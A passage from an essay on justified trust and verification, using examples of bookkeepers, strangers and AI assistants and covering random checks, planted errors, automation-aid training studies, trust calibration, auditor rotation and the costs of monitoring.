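| Joan's audited bookkeeper | Justified | Justified | Justified | Probably, except for skilful forgery |
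| Peter's unaudited bookkeeper | Not justified | Justified unless there is strong reason for doubt | Doubtful, since Peter sees little that could alert him | No |
| A stranger giving directions | Not justified on a strict view | Justified | Justified if nothing seems wrong | Not beforehand, but soon afterwards |
| An old friend accused of theft | Depends on what the friendship has revealed | The accusation may override the default | Only after looking into the accusation | Only if the friend could have seen signs of theft |
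| An AI assistant whose answers the user can't check | Only if others have tested it on similar questions | Disputed | Doubtful, since the user can't recognise most mistakes | Not from using it |

All the positions approve of Joan's trust. They disagree most about Peter, but the practical difference is smaller than it looks. Even if he is entitled to be 98% sure that his bookkeeper is honest, the remaining 2% chance of losing $60,000 over the next five years is an expected loss of $1,200. If a check that exposes invented suppliers costs $300, he should pay for it.

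Almost everyone thinks it reasonable to follow a stranger's directions, which is a problem for strict evidentialists. A more moderate evidentialist can point out that most people know their own neighbourhood and have no reason to lie about it. The traveller will also find out within minutes whether the stranger was right about the station. If that isn't soon enough, he can ask a second stranger, whose agreement would give him good evidence, so that he needn't trust by default. Suppose each stranger is right 90% of the time, and wrong answers are spread evenly over three directions. If two strangers independently agree, the chance that they are right is 99.6%.

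Unlike the traveller, the AI assistant's user never finds out whether an answer was right. Burge's principle may not apply either, because it concerns statements that someone presents as true, and philosophers can dispute whether a program presents anything as true. The user can notice contradictions between answers, but consistent answers may still be wrong. Without feedback, even a long series of questions gives her little more reason to trust the assistant than she had at the start. Her best grounds for trust are other people's tests on similar questions, provided she would have heard about bad results.

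Some questions may not have a correct answer to test against. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker who asks an AI tool which path to take as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. The tool was reliable about distance, but the hiker needed to decide whether distance was what mattered. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust makes sense only when somebody could in principle judge whether the output was correct. A person who asks an assistant whether to change careers can learn little from its reliability figures, though she can check the facts it uses, such as salaries and training costs.

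### Whether machines can be trusted or only relied on

Baier's account of betrayal suggests that nobody can trust a machine. As Zanotti and colleagues summarise the argument, trustworthiness requires the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations, and AI systems have none of these, so they can't be trustworthy. On this view, calling a machine untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

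One reply is that trust doesn't require goodwill. Nguyen's climber trusts her rope without thinking it cares about her, and Ferrario's doctor trusts a diagnostic system by no longer monitoring it. Critics answer that this is merely reliance without checking. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that comparing definitions can settle the dispute, because people disagree about which relationships count as trust. They propose two related notions, one for people and one for AI. Both involve reliability and a person who is vulnerable if that reliability fails, but trustworthy AI must also be fair, reasonably transparent and open to human oversight.

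They give the example of programs that detect skin cancer well on average but perform worse on dark skin. They count this as an ethical failing that someone concerned with overall accuracy could miss. It is also a failure of reliability if we measure reliability separately for each group of patients. But even if a program were equally accurate for everyone, we would still have to decide who is responsible when it is wrong.

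The dispute over the word "trust" makes little difference to how much evidence people need. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. A person can ask whether a system is reliable without deciding what to call her attitude to it, and both sides agree that trust requires reliability. Someone who thinks trust also requires goodwill needs more evidence about human partners, because evidence that a bookkeeper is skilled doesn't show that he is kind, or vice versa.

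Because machines have no goodwill, people have fewer grounds for confidence in them. A bookkeeper who cares about Joan's firm may mention a leaking roof, although nobody hired him to look after the building. If Joan has evidence that he cares, she has some reason to expect him to act well in situations she has never seen. A machine's past performance supports confidence mainly in similar tasks. A person may also work harder on learning that someone depends on him, as the parents hope their teenager will, but accounting software will not calculate more carefully because Peter has faith in it. The company that makes the software might take more care if it expects to lose customers over mistakes, but that is a reason to trust the company rather than the software.

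## How to turn experience into evidence

Peter can't relive the last five years, but most of the paperwork still exists. Someone can check part of the bookkeeper's track record by comparing old invoices with the bank's records and phoning a few suppliers. Few people have time to check everything, so they need to learn as much as possible from a few checks.

### Random checks

Checking randomly chosen items measures how often the partner fails. For a given failure rate, the table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. It uses the formula for a clean-record bound in reverse. The costs assume each check takes $2 of Joan's time.

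| Share of tasks the partner fails | Checks needed if a check catches every failure | Cost | Checks needed if a check catches half of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | $28 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | $118 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | $598 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $5,990 | 5,990 |

The total number of invoices hardly affects how many need checking. If 5% are wrong, checking 59 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether there are a thousand invoices or a million.

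The numbers are valid only if every invoice is equally likely to be chosen. If the clerk fetches the files, he can leave out the bad ones. Joan can also spoil the sample by looking only at invoices above $1,000, because a thief who notices will write invoices for $900. She should choose after the clerk has finished his work, and choose from the bank's list of payments, since a payment he never recorded won't be on his own list. She also needs to check the invoices against a source he doesn't control, because the telephone number on a forged invoice may belong to the forger's friend.

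Checks have to continue after the partner has earned trust, because 59 clean invoices in January are little evidence about a clerk who falls into debt in June. But Joan can check less often. If the clerk starts getting 5% of invoices wrong and she checks one in 20, she will catch a mistake after about 400 invoices on average, at an average cost of 10 cents per invoice. If she checks one in five, she will catch a mistake after about 100 invoices, but the cost will rise to 40 cents per invoice. The clerk can't save his careful work for the invoices she checks, because he can't tell which ones she will choose.

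Random checks are poor at finding a single large failure. If one invoice in a thousand is a fake bill for $50,000, a random check of 59 invoices has only a 6% chance of including it. Joan should therefore check every large payment and a random sample of the small ones.

### Planted errors

Peter reads every monthly summary and has never found a mistake, but he doesn't know how many he would notice. He can find out by having someone plant errors in the summaries and counting how many he catches.

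Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors among 100 real items, and the reviewer catches six of them. Her detection probability is about 30%. If she also found three real errors, there were probably about ten in total, because 3 / 0.3 = 10, and about seven remain. This estimate is rough, because catching six out of 20 is consistent with a detection probability anywhere from about 12% to 54%. That range would mean between six and 25 real errors, even before allowing for luck in finding exactly three.

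The method assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the planted errors are swapped digits and the real ones are misapplied tax rules, the reviewer might catch 30% of the first kind but only 5% of the second. Finding three real errors would then suggest a total of 60 rather than ten. People can only plant kinds of errors they have thought of, so the method is least reliable for failures that nobody expects.

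Airports routinely use planted errors. Software called threat image projection inserts false images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards whether they caught them. Real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise work for years without finding out whether they would spot one.

Planted images may also improve the performance they measure. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Frequent planted images could therefore keep screeners alert, but the screeners' scores would overstate how well they would do without the images. Screeners might also learn to recognise the planted images, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding bombs.

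Someone has to invent the errors, keep a list of them and remove them afterwards. An office that forgets to remove a false invoice may pay it. Peter could also test the bookkeeper directly by slipping in a bill from a supplier that doesn't exist. A careless bookkeeper might pay it, but a thief who invents suppliers would probably spot it at once, so passing the test would suggest that the bookkeeper is careful, not honest.

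### Meeting failures in training

People who rely on a machine can learn about its failures in training, before a failure can do harm. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated life-support system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only warned that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

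The lesson applied only to the kind of failure people had experienced. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the reverse case with 23 engineering students. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for some students and reported all ten for the others. When it later missed a fault, 18% of the students who had experienced such failures overlooked it too, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. But the training did not make students check diagnoses more carefully, and 74% of them followed a wrong one.

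A single early failure can have a lasting effect on how carefully people check an aid. Manzey and his colleagues gave 88 students a diagnostic aid that gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Half of the students had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these, 4.5% followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20% of the others. Among students who used the aid for longer, those who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. They kept checking even as their trust slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses.

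Even complete checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. A manager can likewise open every invoice and not take in what they say.

These experiments lasted hours, and nobody knows how long the effect would persist through months of reliable performance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following imperfect decision aids into error. The results above fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". To get the most from such training, an employer would have to identify every important kind of failure and include it.

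### Calibrating trust or only lowering it

Making people trust a partner less does not necessarily make their trust more accurate. Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts every answer. After a warning, she accepts half of them at random, which gives her 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The warning has lowered her trust without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones. If she had learned when the AI tends to fail, she might have accepted 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

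People can learn when to trust an AI if they get immediate feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 participants. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw an AI's answer about some moving dots and how confident it was, guessed whether the answer was right, and then learned whether it was. The dots gave no clue, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. Those with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten. By then they were also accepting 92% of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

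When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other versions. All the versions were unusually favourable to learning, since someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In the trivia tournaments, the AIs' stated confidence was much less informative.

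Without feedback, brief experience may teach people little about when to trust a system, as the students who talked to an always-wrong adviser also showed. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 British adults rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions without learning the true diagnoses. Their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants received different introductions beforehand, and some saw how rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's assessment. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. But the set of cases people saw explained far more of the differences between them than the introduction did.

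Telling people about a flaw can also make them too suspicious. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues had people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One version displayed an average confidence of 80%, and only 26% of its users noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told users about the problem and gave them feedback, and 74% noticed. These users followed fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones, so they ended up no more accurate. They had learned to discount the AI's confidence, but they also came to doubt its ability to identify cities, which hadn't changed.

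People may also learn only part of what they could when one partner corrects another. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser. Some advisers overlooked an invalid course, but every participant ended up with a valid schedule, in some cases because an AI caught the mistake. Participants had less trust in advisers who had made a mistake and were less willing to use them again. This was reasonable, since a corrected mistake is still evidence about the person who made it.

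Catching the mistake should also have raised trust in the AI. If a good checking system catches 90% of mistakes and a poor one 45%, a single catch doubles the odds that the system is good. Yet trust in the AI did not rise detectably, though participants saw only one such interaction, so a small rise could have been missed. Similarly, a manager who sees software catch a bookkeeper's error may remember the error but forget that the software caught it.

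In an earlier study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, people who corrected an image-recognition system trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, whether it got better, got worse or stayed the same. Correcting the system therefore seems to have lowered their trust without matching it more closely to performance. The researchers suggest that the time spent correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember than the correct answers.

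Their later work supports this only in part. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) expanded the study to 107 people, using a system that was always 80% accurate. People who redrew the boxes around faces thought the system had changed more for the worse than did people who only marked its answers right or wrong. But the two groups did not differ reliably in their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. Correcting the system also had no negative effect when the task was to choose the words that best indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion.

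Keeping a tally can protect against this kind of bias. If Joan spends an hour sorting out one bad invoice, the clerk may seem hopeless to her that evening, but her tally would show that the other 99 invoices she checked were correct.

### Fresh eyes

Someone who has checked the same partner for years may keep missing the same thing. If each yearly audit has a 30% chance of catching a thief in Joan's firm, he has a 17% chance of getting through five, but only if the audits are independent. If the same auditor runs the same tests every year, a thief who forges documents well enough to pass the first audit may pass them all. His chance of getting through all five is then 70%, and five clean audits are no better evidence of honesty than one. A new auditor might ask for different documents.

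Regulators have used this argument to require rotation. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to hand over after five years, though the audit firm can stay. The European Union also requires listed companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years but later in some cases.

A serious drawback of changing auditors is the loss of knowledge about the client. A new auditor doesn't know which warehouse is usually half empty in March or which manager answers questions vaguely. In 2004, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy reported that fraudulent financial statements were more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that they became more likely after a long relationship. This is evidence against changing firms often, but the new auditors may not have been to blame, because companies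 in trouble may change auditors more often. Some may do so because the old auditor asked awkward questions.

Changing only the lead partner preserves more of the firm's knowledge. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied mandatory partner rotation in China, using records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. In 2014 they reported that corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The rise before the handover suggests that partners work more carefully when they know a successor will soon see the file. The results cover the years around a rotation, so they do not show that audits improve permanently.

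Rotation is also expensive. When the US General Accounting Office surveyed large audit firms in 2003, nearly all expected the first audit under mandatory firm rotation to cost over 20% more than later ones. The firms had an interest in opposing the rule, but learning about a new client clearly takes time.

A small firm can get some of the benefit more cheaply. American bank regulators have long advised banks to make employees take two consecutive weeks off each year while somebody else does their work. When Peter's bookkeeper is on holiday, a temporary replacement who opens the post may wonder why one supplier has no telephone number. This works only if she handles the difficult items herself instead of leaving them for his return.

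### What checking does to the relationship

Even an easy and accurate check may do harm if the partner resents it. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, describes an experiment that supports this concern. One player, acting as a worker, received 120 points and decided how many to give up for an employer, who gained two points for each one. Before the worker decided, the employer could require a minimum contribution. In the version with a minimum of ten, workers gave an average of 23 points when the employer didn't impose it and 17.5 when the employer did.

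Most workers who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. A worker who had planned to give 30 points might give exactly 10 once the employer demanded 10. Many employers seem to have anticipated this, since most chose not to set a minimum, according to Falk and Kosfeld's earlier version of the paper, *Distrust* (2004). But control did not always lose money overall, because a high enough minimum can force selfish workers to give enough extra to outweigh what other workers hold back.

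The effect was weaker in later repetitions. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) describes three repetitions of the experiment with 364 people. The researchers later added a fourth, and in 2012 they reported that their results largely conflicted with the original ones. Some workers gave less when an employer controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh what the employer gained from control.

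The game also differs from an audit because a minimum restricts what the worker can do, while a check of last month's invoices leaves an honest clerk free to work as he likes. But the players were strangers, and a check may hurt more when it comes from a friend. The experiments therefore give Joan a reason to be careful about how she checks, but not a reason to stop checking.

A check signals less distrust when it is routine. If Joan examines the clerk's work only when she suspects him, he can rightly take a check as a sign of suspicion. If she has checked one invoice in 20 since his first day, a check is equally likely whether or not she suspects him (a likelihood ratio of 1), so he has no reason to feel accused. This fits later experiments on control, in which imposing a minimum did less hidden harm when it did not single out one person. Joan can help by choosing the invoices with a random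 number generator and having the auditor examine her own expenses too.

Peter has a harder problem, because a first audit after five years may look like an accusation. He can truthfully say that he should have arranged one from the start, and that an auditor will now check everyone's work each year, including his own. The audits may also benefit an honest bookkeeper. If money ever goes missing, he can use a series of good audits to show that he probably didn't take it, rather than just asking people to believe him.
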